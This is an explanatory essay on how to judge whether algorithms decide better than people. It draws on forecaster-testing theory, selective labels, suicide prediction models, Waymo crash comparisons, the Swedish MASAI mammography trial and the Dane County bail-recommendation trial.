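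Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that many tests besides calibration share this weakness. If a test ends after a finite time and is unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows only how the test works can also pass it with high probability, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts at random in a way tailored to the test. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys the results that followed.

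This changes when there are two forecasters to compare. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test doesn't use forecasts about situations that never arose. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) starts from three conditions that a fair comparison should meet and arrives at essentially one test, which is closely related to the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the events that happened. In the bail example, each rearrest halves the ratio of the machine's likelihood to the judge's (0.2/0.4), and each person who isn't rearrested multiplies it by 4/3 (0.8/0.6). After 22 rearrests among 100 people, and treating the cases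 as independent, the record is about 1,300 times as probable under the machine's forecasts as under the judge's.

This shows that 20% was a much better forecast than 40% for this group, but it doesn't show that the machine's forecasts match the true risks. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) proves that experts can all pass a test that compares them even if none of them knows anything.

### What forecasts about the action taken can miss

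A forecasting contest tests knowledge only about options that someone takes. In Babichenko's own example, in the situation where the adviser knows more, his extra knowledge concerns only periods in which the decision-maker plays safe. Whenever she takes the risky option, both of them put the chance of a good result at 0.8, so their forecasts tie. Similarly, a machine used in court would get no credit in the contest if it could predict which detained people would have behaved, but had no extra information about the people whom the judge releases.

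When the decision-maker knows more, she forecasts 0.8 and the adviser, using only his own information, forecasts 0.6. Their mean squared errors are 0.16 and 0.20, so she wins. But if the adviser realises that she takes the risky option only when she has good grounds, he can raise his forecast for those periods to 0.8, and they tie in this situation too. The contest can therefore fail to separate the two situations. It works if her extra knowledge affects the forecasts for the options taken and the decision itself doesn't reveal that knowledge.

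Forecasts can also influence which option someone takes, so paying for accurate forecasts can lead to a worse choice. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will invest in whichever looks better after hearing from the expert, and will pay the expert for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert did not change the forecast for wind. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect a reward of 2/9.

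Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a related temptation to steer people towards predictable options. A project with a 50% chance of success is harder to forecast than one with a 25% chance, so a forecaster paid for accuracy does better if the client takes the worse project. Hudson's remedy is to score each forecaster relative to a rival. An easy case then helps both equally, so neither gains from steering towards it. However, the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which we cannot assume when testing who knows more. With unequal knowledge, a forecaster can still gain by steering the decision towards the cases that the rival understands least. The solar expert did this, and was also paid relative to an earlier forecast.

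Chen and colleagues show that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision-maker takes each option with nonzero probability. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that the decision-maker must therefore sometimes choose an option that looks worse, and that making such choices very rare makes the experts' rewards erratic and the possible losses large. The paper suggests asking instead for forecasts of something related that will become visible whichever option the decision-maker takes.

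A court could prevent some of the steering by collecting the machine's forecasts and keeping them from the judge until after the ruling. A judge who wanted to win could still release mainly the people she thought she could forecast better than the machine could. Courts would also have to get judges to write down probabilities.

### How well the model fits people and machines

The least realistic assumption is that one agent knows everything the other knows. The judge may have heard Clark's brother make a threat that no database contains, while the machine draws on thousands of past cases that the judge has never seen. When each has information the other lacks, the question "who is better informed?" may have no answer. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), which studies when to hand a decision to someone with private information, notes that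 the standard ordering leaves some sources of information unranked. In the model of *The Value of Context* (2024), a human evaluator can choose what to ask next based on what has already come up, but a black-box algorithm cannot. This limitation applies more to a fixed risk score than to a chatbot that asks questions.

When each side knows something the other doesn't, it may be more useful to ask what each would add. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calculates how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from a piece of information beyond what the human decisions already contain. Like this ideal decision-maker, Babichenko's agents make perfect use of what they know, so the better-informed one can never do worse. A real judge who sees the machine's score alongside everything else has more information than the machine, but may still choose worse.

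The model also assumes that everybody values the results in the same way. If a machine recommends release and a judge detains, both may put the risk at 20% but use different loss weights. Choices alone don't show whether they differ on the risk or on the weights. Forecasts are more useful here because they separate what someone expects from what they want.

Babichenko's positive theorem is of little practical use to courts, because few judges would detain people at random to win a contest, and a risk score that wasn't trained for the contest doesn't follow a strategy for winning it. The honest agents in his safe-and-risky example are more like real judges and risk scores, but the record can fail to show which of those agents is better informed. He also assumes that results arrive at once. A court may wait months to learn whether someone offends, and he expects delay to make the observer's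 task harder.

On the other hand, his observer sees much less than a court does, only a decision, a recommendation and a result for each period. That suits his example of a government, where, as he says, people can dispute which other country or past period is comparable. A court's files also contain ages, charges and criminal histories, and different judges in the same building rule differently on similar defendants.

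## Better at what, and better than which human

In the comparison over 100 released people, the machine predicted rearrest better than the judge. The court might still be right to keep the judge, because accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions, and even a good decision can have a bad outcome. A different judge might have predicted rearrest better than the machine.

### Predictions, decisions and outcomes

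A prediction is better if it comes closer to what happens, and a decision rule is better if its average loss is lower. Outcomes are better if people end up better off when someone acts on the rule. In suicide prediction, a method can be much better in one of these senses than in another.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* pools the results of 102 models. On average, the models flag 44% of the people who later die by suicide and leave unflagged 84% of those who don't. Their area under the curve is 0.79, so a randomly chosen person who dies by suicide has a 79% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. That is respectable for a prediction about human behaviour, but suicide is rare, even among psychiatric patients. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 will die by suicide, roughly the rate the pooled figures imply, the models would flag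 44 of those 100 and about 1,580 of the others.

| | Will die by suicide | Will not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 44 | 1,584 | 1,628 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 8,316 | 8,372 |

Fewer than 3% of the flagged people will die by suicide. A rule that flagged nobody would be right in about 99% of the 10,000 cases, while the model is right in about 84%, so counting correct predictions would favour the useless rule.

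Compared with doing nothing, acting on the flags removes 44 false negatives and adds 1,584 false positives. If a false negative counts as a loss of 1 and a false positive as a loss of w, acting is better only if 1,584w is less than 44, which means w must be below 1/36. With the same predictions, an unnecessary phone call from a nurse might meet that condition, but three unnecessary weeks on a locked ward almost certainly would not.

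Outcomes depend on how well the action works. If a phone call prevents one death in ten, using the model saves about four of the 44 people. Suppose a second model flags only 20 of the 100, but a call saves half of them. The second model is worse at finding people at risk, but using it saves ten lives. The loss formula doesn't capture this difference, just as it didn't for the arrestees who offend whatever the judge decides.

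### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists were comparing human and statistical predictions long before machine learning. In a 1954 book, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty forecasting studies on subjects including academic performance and parole violations. He found that statistical methods consistently outperformed skilled professionals, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, but many clinicians didn't believe him.

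*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) defines the two methods that such studies compare. In the clinical method, a person combines the information in their head, while in the actuarial method, a fixed rule combines it. A person can still supply information to the rule, such as a nurse's rating of a patient's mood. When the rule does better, this shows that people are worse at combining information, but not whether they are good at noticing it.

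One example is a rule that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg devised for telling psychosis from neurosis. It adds three scores from a personality questionnaire and subtracts two others. The rule was right for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 people who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues gathered 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither was much more accurate than the other.

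In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists and a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) predicted which of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right about 67% of them and the therapists about 63%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model didn't improve it. The researchers found no link between therapists' confidence and their accuracy.

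*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* holds that later meta-analyses also support mechanical prediction, and that few practitioners use it, partly because many of them do not think their decisions are suboptimal. Selective labels may partly explain this, since a recruiter never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

These studies mostly compare overall accuracy. Someone choosing between a clinician and a formula also needs to know how many mistakes of each kind the two make.

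### When the winner depends on the loss weight

Suppose a machine and a human each decide the same 100 cases, and an evaluator somehow knows all the right answers.

| | False negatives | False positives | Loss | Loss at w = 1 | Loss at w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 10 | 30 | 10 + 30w | 40 | 25 |
| Human | 20 | 15 | 20 + 15w | 35 | 27.5 |

The human makes fewer mistakes in total, so the human is better if both kinds count the same. Switching to the machine avoids 10 false negatives and adds 15 false positives, so it is worthwhile only if a false positive is less than 10/15, or two thirds, as bad as a false negative. If the cases are possible cancers and a false positive means one extra scan, w might be 0.1, which gives the machine a weighted error total of 13 and the human 21.5. If they are bail hearings, someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person is as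 bad as letting a crime happen should prefer the human. People can agree about every number in the table's first two columns and still choose differently because they weigh the errors differently.

Anyone who sets the weight w after seeing the table can choose the winner. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing w beforehand, or by reporting that the winner changes at w = 2/3, so that readers can apply their own weight.

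The machine may also be no better or worse than the human at telling cases apart, and differ only in recommending action more readily. Most machines give a score, and whoever runs one can move the cut-off above which it recommends action. Suppose they raise the cut-off until the machine makes 20 false negatives, as many as the human. If it then makes 12 false positives, it beats the human at every positive w. If it makes 18, the human beats this stricter version at every positive w, and the machine is better only at its original cut-off, for people who put w below two thirds. Comparing a human with a machine at a single cut-off can therefore make the machine look worse than it could be. Nobody can adjust a human so precisely, although a hospital can ask its doctors to be more cautious.

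### What the measured outcome leaves out

Evaluators can count mistakes only when somebody has recorded the outcome. The recorded outcome is often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. The child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives over 15,000 calls a year, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses the county's records, with over 800 pieces of information about each referral, to train models that predict whether a child will be officially placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. Placement is a proxy because call workers are also trying to prevent harms that don't lead to one.

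Suppose the county can investigate 20 calls in every 100, and a worker and a machine each choose 20. These numbers are invented.

| Result of the investigation | Machine's 20 | Worker's 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child later placed away from home | 12 | 9 |
| Child stays home and serious neglect stops | 2 | 6 |
| Nothing found | 6 | 5 |

The machine wins 12 to 9 if only placements count, but the worker wins 15 to 14 if stopping neglect counts equally. Comparing them on placements alone is unfair to the worker because it leaves out part of what she was trying to achieve. Researchers call this *omitted payoff bias*.

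A placement is also a decision by officials. If they remove poor children from their families more readily than rich children in similar danger, a machine can score well by predicting that habit. Collecting more placement records wouldn't help, because the new records would reflect the same habit.

Omitted payoffs can also become an excuse, because whenever a machine does better on the recorded outcomes, someone can say the human had other aims. An evaluator can test this defence if it is specific. If the worker says she was looking for hungry children, the calls she chose and the machine rejected should turn up more hungry children than the calls the machine chose and she rejected. If they don't, she was either not acting on that aim or not good at it.

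### The average driver

"Better than a human" also doesn't specify which human. Driving is a good example because humans and machines do the same job and a crash is visible whoever is driving.

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. Human Progress reports that the taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for humans, a reduction of 82%.

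The independent study by Teoh and colleagues, at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It is a preprint submitted to a journal. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Some figures for particular crash types are much less certain. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than humans did, but that figure is based on two crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

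There were no deaths in the Waymo crashes, but that is only weak evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes about one time in three.

Crash records for human drivers leave out many crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human rate of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate falls to about 2.6 and Waymo's is still 74% lower. Teoh and colleagues left the human figures unchanged and removed minor incidents from the robotaxi data. They read each company report and asked whether a reasonable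 person would have gone to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of 736 crashes across all companies.

That test is subjective, but the company reports support it. They mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers rated "no", 42% of those rated "maybe" and 68% of those rated "yes". Nobody has found a good correction for the most minor bumps. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) called their comparison for the broadest class of crashes inconclusive because they had trouble estimating a matching human rate.

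The human crash rate also depends on where people were driving. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give human drivers 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives them 6.71, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. The years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area apart from freeways, while Waymo adjusted the city's rate towards the places where its taxis drive most. Waymo's taxis had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than the first group of humans and 90% fewer than the second. The second comparison comes closer to measuring how a person would have done on the same trips, but it relies on a model and on a company with an interest in the result. Time of day matters too, and *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reports that the company has two more peer-reviewed studies on how time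 and place change crash risk.

Because Waymo's cars are new, perhaps the fair comparison is with humans driving new cars. Di Lillo and colleagues made that comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their results as 88% fewer property damage claims for Waymo than for all drivers, and 86% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. For injury claims, the figures were 92% and 90%. These percentages imply that drivers of the newest cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than all drivers, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's lead.

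A passenger who doesn't take a robotaxi will often take an Uber, so the relevant comparison is with the Uber driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers. Cruise's rate was significantly higher than the human drivers' and Waymo's was lower, though the data included only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

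Even when driverless cars are compared with the right human drivers, empty cars affect the result because their crashes can't injure a passenger. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using the more serious driverless crashes of several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Whether to exclude them depends on the question. Someone choosing a taxi cares about crashes with a passenger on board, while a city counting all injuries may want to include empty cars because they reduce the number of people hurt.

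### The best driver and the careful one

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. The headline of Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) complains instead that the human standard is too low. Teoh and colleagues accept both how humans actually drive and how well a human could drive as legitimate comparisons. They chose the first partly because the data are easier to get.

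If the worst tenth of human miles produced half of all human crashes, the other nine tenths would have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 1.28 would still be 43% lower. The worst tenth would have to produce about 72% of the crashes before the rest of human driving matched Waymo. This calculation ignores differences in streets, but it suggests that drunk and distracted drivers don't fully explain Waymo's lead unless crashes are very concentrated in their miles.

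Nobody could identify the best human driver from crash records, though comparing the machine with that driver sounds more demanding. At 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on ordinary streets would have one about every 25 years, so millions of mediocre drivers have spotless records.

Luck can make one judge look better than the others even where results come quickly. If 29 judges, each with a true accuracy of 62%, decided 100 separate cases each, the top score would typically be about 72%. An evaluator comparing a machine with the best human has to choose that person on one set of cases and run the comparison on another.

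Waymo has argued for a higher standard than the average driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects comparison with drivers at their worst and aims for a benchmark that reflects "a nominal safe driver's behavior". Crash statistics don't describe such a driver, so someone has to build a model of one.

In 2022, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published simulations that did this. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with a model driver. The model driver is sober, never looks away from the danger, and has reaction times drawn from real drivers. It avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% of the crashes and cut the risk by 93%.

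Like the replayed games of Freeciv, the simulations show both alternatives in the same situation. However, the set of crashes was small, and the results depend on how well the company modelled the human, its own car and everyone else on the road. The choice of crashes also favours any replacement driver, because it includes only cases that the real people failed to handle. The test doesn't count new mistakes that a machine might make in situations that people deal with every day. Crash rates on real roads include those mistakes, so the two kinds of evidence work best together.

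The "careful and competent" driver in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act is also idealised, and neither the Act nor the 2026 draft principles specify a crash rate for this driver. If that rate were one crash per million miles, a fleet with Waymo's rate of 1.28 would fail. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

If the standard sets no number, a regulator could apply it to a whole fleet or to individual incidents, and the results may differ. Suppose a fleet has fewer crashes than careful drivers would, but one of its cars drives into a flooded underpass that any careful driver would have avoided. The fleet meets the standard on average, even though the car fell below it in that incident. To identify that failure, someone has to say what a careful and competent driver would have done on reaching the flood.

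## What a randomised trial settles and what it can only bound

Researchers who compare Waymo's cars with human drivers have to adjust for streets, hours and the age of the cars, because nobody randomly assigned trips to machines or human drivers. A randomised trial uses random assignment, like the coin toss between the doctor's choices and the machine's, so the groups differ only by chance. Those chance differences tend to shrink as the trial grows. If 20% of people would have a bad outcome, the rate in a random group of 100 will typically differ from that figure by about 4 percentage points, and in a group of 10,000 by about 0.4.

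### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's Mammography Screening with AI trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

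The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. These cancers become known regardless of how the radiologists read the scan, so researchers can observe the outcome in both groups.

The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. This is the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. But two groups with about 90 cases each will typically differ by around 13 by chance, and the gap was 11. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

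The trial was designed to show something weaker, that reading with the software is not much worse. Its planners would accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened. The software passed narrowly, because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Whether that saving would justify the risk of 20% more interval cancers is a value judgement, much like the choice of a loss weight.

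The software's advantage is clearer in *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with the software therefore missed a smaller share of cancers without a higher rate of false alarms, so it did better however the two errors are weighted.

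Sensitivity, however, counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would never have made a woman ill. The percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with the software and 260 without it, which fits the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Yet the software's group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless that group happened to have more cancers to find, most of the extra tumours would not have come to light within two years. Some would have made women ill later, and some perhaps never would have. Once a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done, just as nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

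The trial also provides little evidence about the software on its own, because it compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who didn't, and at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. It can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the highlighting, since the software group got both. The scans date from 2021 and 2022, but the final report appeared in January 2026, so manufacturers may already have replaced the version that the trial tested.

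### When the judge only sees a recommendation

A court cannot easily hand half its bail decisions to a machine, because the law may require a judge to make them. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore randomised only whether the judge saw a risk score, which a computer calculated for every case. The trial ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to 2019. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 948 in which the judge had the score and 943 in which she ruled without it.

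Unlike the Swedish trial, this one has selective labels, so the evaluator can count the false negatives in each group but not the false positives. The evaluator can still work out how much the recommendation changes the number of false positives. Here are invented results for 100 arrestees in each group.

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes free and offends | 14 | 13 |
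| Goes free and behaves | 56 | 62 |
| Has to post bail | 30 | 25 |

Let G be the number in every 100 who would behave if released. Nobody knows G, but the lottery makes it the same in both groups, apart from luck. In the first group, 56 of these people went free, so the judge needlessly demanded bail from the other G − 56. In the second group, she needlessly demanded it from G − 62. The change is

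(G − 62) − (G − 56) = −6.

If G is 70, the judge made 14 false positives alone and 8 with the recommendation. If G is 80, she made 24 alone and 18 with it. She made six fewer with the recommendation either way, and this difference is identified even though neither count is. Since the recommendation also prevents one false negative, it reduces the loss by 1 + 6w per 100 cases.

This works whatever the judge's reasons are, even if she responds to a threat in the courtroom that no database contains, because the evaluator never has to assume that the people she released resemble those she didn't. The method does require that a recommendation affect the arrestee only through the ruling, and that it not change the ruling in any other case. The second condition could fail if a judge who sees the scores in half her cases learns to guess them in the rest. The two groups would then become more alike,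 and the trial would understate the effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests to make such spillover less likely.

### The algorithm on its own

No group in the trial shows what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions. But the evaluator has the algorithm's recommendation in every case and can look at the cases where it differs from the judge's decision.

In another 100 invented cases, the choice is again between release and detention. The judge releases 70 people, 30 of whom the algorithm would detain. Police later rearrest 6 of those 30. The algorithm would also release 4 people whom the judge detained. The two agree in the remaining 66 cases, so any mistakes there are the same for both.

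The results for the 30 are known. The algorithm would have avoided 6 false negatives and added 24 false positives, making 18 more errors than the judge. The outcomes for the other 4 are unknown. If all of them would have behaved, the judge made 4 false positives that the algorithm would have avoided, and the difference falls to 14. If all of them would have offended, releasing them adds 4 false negatives, and the difference rises to 22. If both kinds of error count equally, the algorithm therefore makes between 14 and 22 more errors than the judge.

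With other weights, the algorithm's extra loss lies between 20w − 6 and 24w − 2. The judge is certainly better if w is above 0.3, and the algorithm is certainly better if w is below 1/12. Between those values, which of them is better depends on the 4.

A milder algorithm would detain only 8 of the 70 and release 10 people whom the judge detained. Police later rearrest 3 of the 8, so detaining them avoids 3 errors but adds 5, a net increase of 2. Releasing the 10 could add or remove up to 10 errors. In total, the algorithm could make anywhere from 8 fewer errors than the judge to 12 more. The trial cannot show which of them is better, because it doesn't reveal how many of the 10 would have offended. If fewer than 4 would have, the algorithm makes fewer errors.

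The judge presumably thought all 10 were dangerous, but the evaluator wants to know whether she was right. A court could find out by releasing some of them by lottery, but few would agree to. Researchers who studied bail in New York looked instead at how similar defendants behaved after more lenient judges released them.

The width of the range of possible losses is (1 + w) times the number of people whom the judge detains and the algorithm would release. At equal weights, the range is 8 errors wide for the first algorithm and 20 for the second. Trials like this are therefore good at exposing an algorithm that is too harsh, but much less able to vindicate one that would release more people. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to use algorithms to reduce the jail population.

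Having two groups helps a little. Suppose the algorithm would release 70 people in each group of 100. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 60 of the 70, of whom 9 offend and 51 behave. With it, she releases 66 of the 70, of whom 10 offend and 56 behave. Because of the lottery, the two sets of 70 should be alike, so at least 10 people in each would offend if released and at least 56 would behave. That leaves only 4 outcomes uncertain in each set, even though the judge detained 10 people in the first.

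Similarly, in Dane County, the judge without the score demanded cash bail from 9.4% of all arrestees despite a recommendation to release them. Using only the cases decided without the score, the range for each kind of error would be 9.4 percentage points wide. Adding the cases decided with the score and the arrestees' recorded characteristics reduced this to about 6 points.

### What the Dane County trial found

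The table shows how many more errors per 100 cases each alternative made than the judge alone, when the outcome is a new crime. The figures come from Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* or from simple arithmetic on its results. The ranges in the first row are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance. Those in the second row are estimated bounds, which allow for the unseen outcomes but not for chance.

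| Compared with the judge alone | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with the recommendation | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) |
| Risk score alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |

The recommendation influenced the judge. She agreed with it in about 70% of cases when she couldn't see it and 75% when she could. But she demanded cash bail from roughly a quarter of arrestees either way, and there is no sign that seeing the recommendation helped her choose which ones. All three estimates point towards more errors with the recommendation, although none is statistically significant.

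Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise and say that the error rate is unchanged. That seems too strong. The interval runs from about 3 fewer errors per 100 to 11 more, which makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out considerable harm.

The score alone is harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail for about 36% of arrestees when she required it for about 25%. The finding that it would have produced more false positives than she did is statistically significant, and the estimated lower bound is 6.7 more per 100 cases. It could have produced either more or fewer false negatives.

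Whether the score is worse overall than the judge depends on the loss weight w, which is how bad a false positive (a needless demand for bail) is relative to a false negative (a missed crime). Ben-Michael and colleagues tested values of w from 0.01 to 100 and found that the data favour the judge when w is at least 1.78 and never favour the score. The estimated bounds alone would favour the judge from about w = 0.6, so much of the uncertainty is sampling error, which a larger trial could reduce. At equal weights, the overall result for new crimes is still ambiguous, although the paper says that people should prefer the judge when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative or worse.

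For non-white arrestees, the score's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's even at equal weights. For white arrestees and for women, the results were ambiguous at every weight tested. Women made up about a fifth of the cases, so the results for them may be ambiguous partly because the sample was small.

The threshold also depends on which outcome counts. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Only 5% of the arrestees committed a violent crime, so on that measure almost everyone who has to post bail is a false positive, which makes a harsh rule look bad. But someone who cares mainly about violence might also choose a much lower w, because the missed crimes are more serious.

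The same data can test any other algorithm that evaluators can run on the old case files. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the risk score, and asked whether to release the person or demand cash bail. Llama 3 produced substantially more false positives than the real judge, overall and in every subgroup. Differences in false negatives were generally not significant.

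This is a narrow test of language models. The prompt listed 12 characteristics of each arrestee. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a judge may also have a police officer's affidavit and hear from a defence lawyer about the person's job and family. The model was told to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risks of release, but not how much each should count. A different instruction might have made it more lenient.

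The risk score has a similar problem, because the fixed formula that turns its ratings into a recommendation could set a higher bar for cash bail. The trial shows that both machines recommended bail too readily compared with this judge, at least if false positives are given a high weight, but not that they were worse at telling dangerous people from harmless ones. An evaluator could raise the bar and repeat the analysis, but a more lenient score would release more of the people from whom the judge demanded bail, which would widen the bounds.

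A court could also use the score in only some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for choosing those cases, requiring that higher risk ratings never make the rule less likely to use the score. The rule they found would show the judge the recommendation only when the score flags a risk of violence and the other two ratings are fairly high. The estimated benefit is about 1 fewer error per 100 cases. They also looked for cases in which the judge should simply follow the score, and again found only those with many risk factors. For this second rule, they let the score override the judge only if it would do better even under the worst assumption about the unseen outcomes. The judge's decision stands wherever the data can't show which is better. A court that started with the algorithm and required the same proof before overriding it could therefore end up with a different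 rule.

### How far the bail results reach

The data are interim. According to *aihuman*, the team's software package, they cover half of the study's observations and, for those, only half of the follow-up period. The team uses them "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The published paper also calls the results an illustration, although its abstract states them as findings.

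The short follow-up could bias the comparison in the judge's favour. Suppose police rearrest 3 more of the 30 people in the first worked example after the interim data end. The algorithm would then have avoided 9 false negatives and added 21 false positives, and it would have made between 8 and 16 more errors than the judge, down from between 14 and 22.

It is also unclear how widely the results apply. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, but not how many judges took part. If there were only a few, even 1,891 cases could show very little about judges elsewhere. The confidence intervals account for chance in which cases came before the court, but not in which judges decided them. The same risk score might look much better compared with a judge who detains more people or chooses them less carefully.

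Finally, the trial scores every decision by Y(release) alone, although cash bail affects people very differently. Someone who pays, goes home the same day and doesn't offend counts as one false positive, and so does someone who can't pay and spends months in jail but wouldn't have offended if released. The records are also unclear about the alternative, a signature bond, because some people who get one stay in jail when immigration or other authorities ask for a hold. If they commit no crime there, the judge appears to have made a safe release.

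The definition can also make a harsh algorithm look better than it is. Suppose that, in the first example, the algorithm would have set cash bail for the 6 people whom police rearrested, instead of detaining them. If 3 of them would have paid it and offended anyway, the algorithm would have prevented only 3 crimes, but the formula counts 6 avoided false negatives. Counting only the crimes it prevents would raise its excess to between 17 and 25 errors. The trial cannot show how many of the 6 would have paid and offended, because it records only what they did after the judge released them, not what they would have done if bail had been set.

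## Using differences between judges to recover hidden outcomes

A trial that randomises only a recommendation cannot show how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. But another judge in the same courthouse might have released some similar people, and the court would then know what they did. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues built a method on this idea in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which also named the difficulty. They call the method *contraction* because it starts with everyone a lenient judge released and shrinks that group.

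### How contraction works

Suppose that two judges each hear 1,000 cases, assigned more or less at random. The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 180 of them fail to return to court. The stricter judge releases 800, and 150 fail to return. An evaluator wants to know whether an algorithm would have chosen a better 800 to release.

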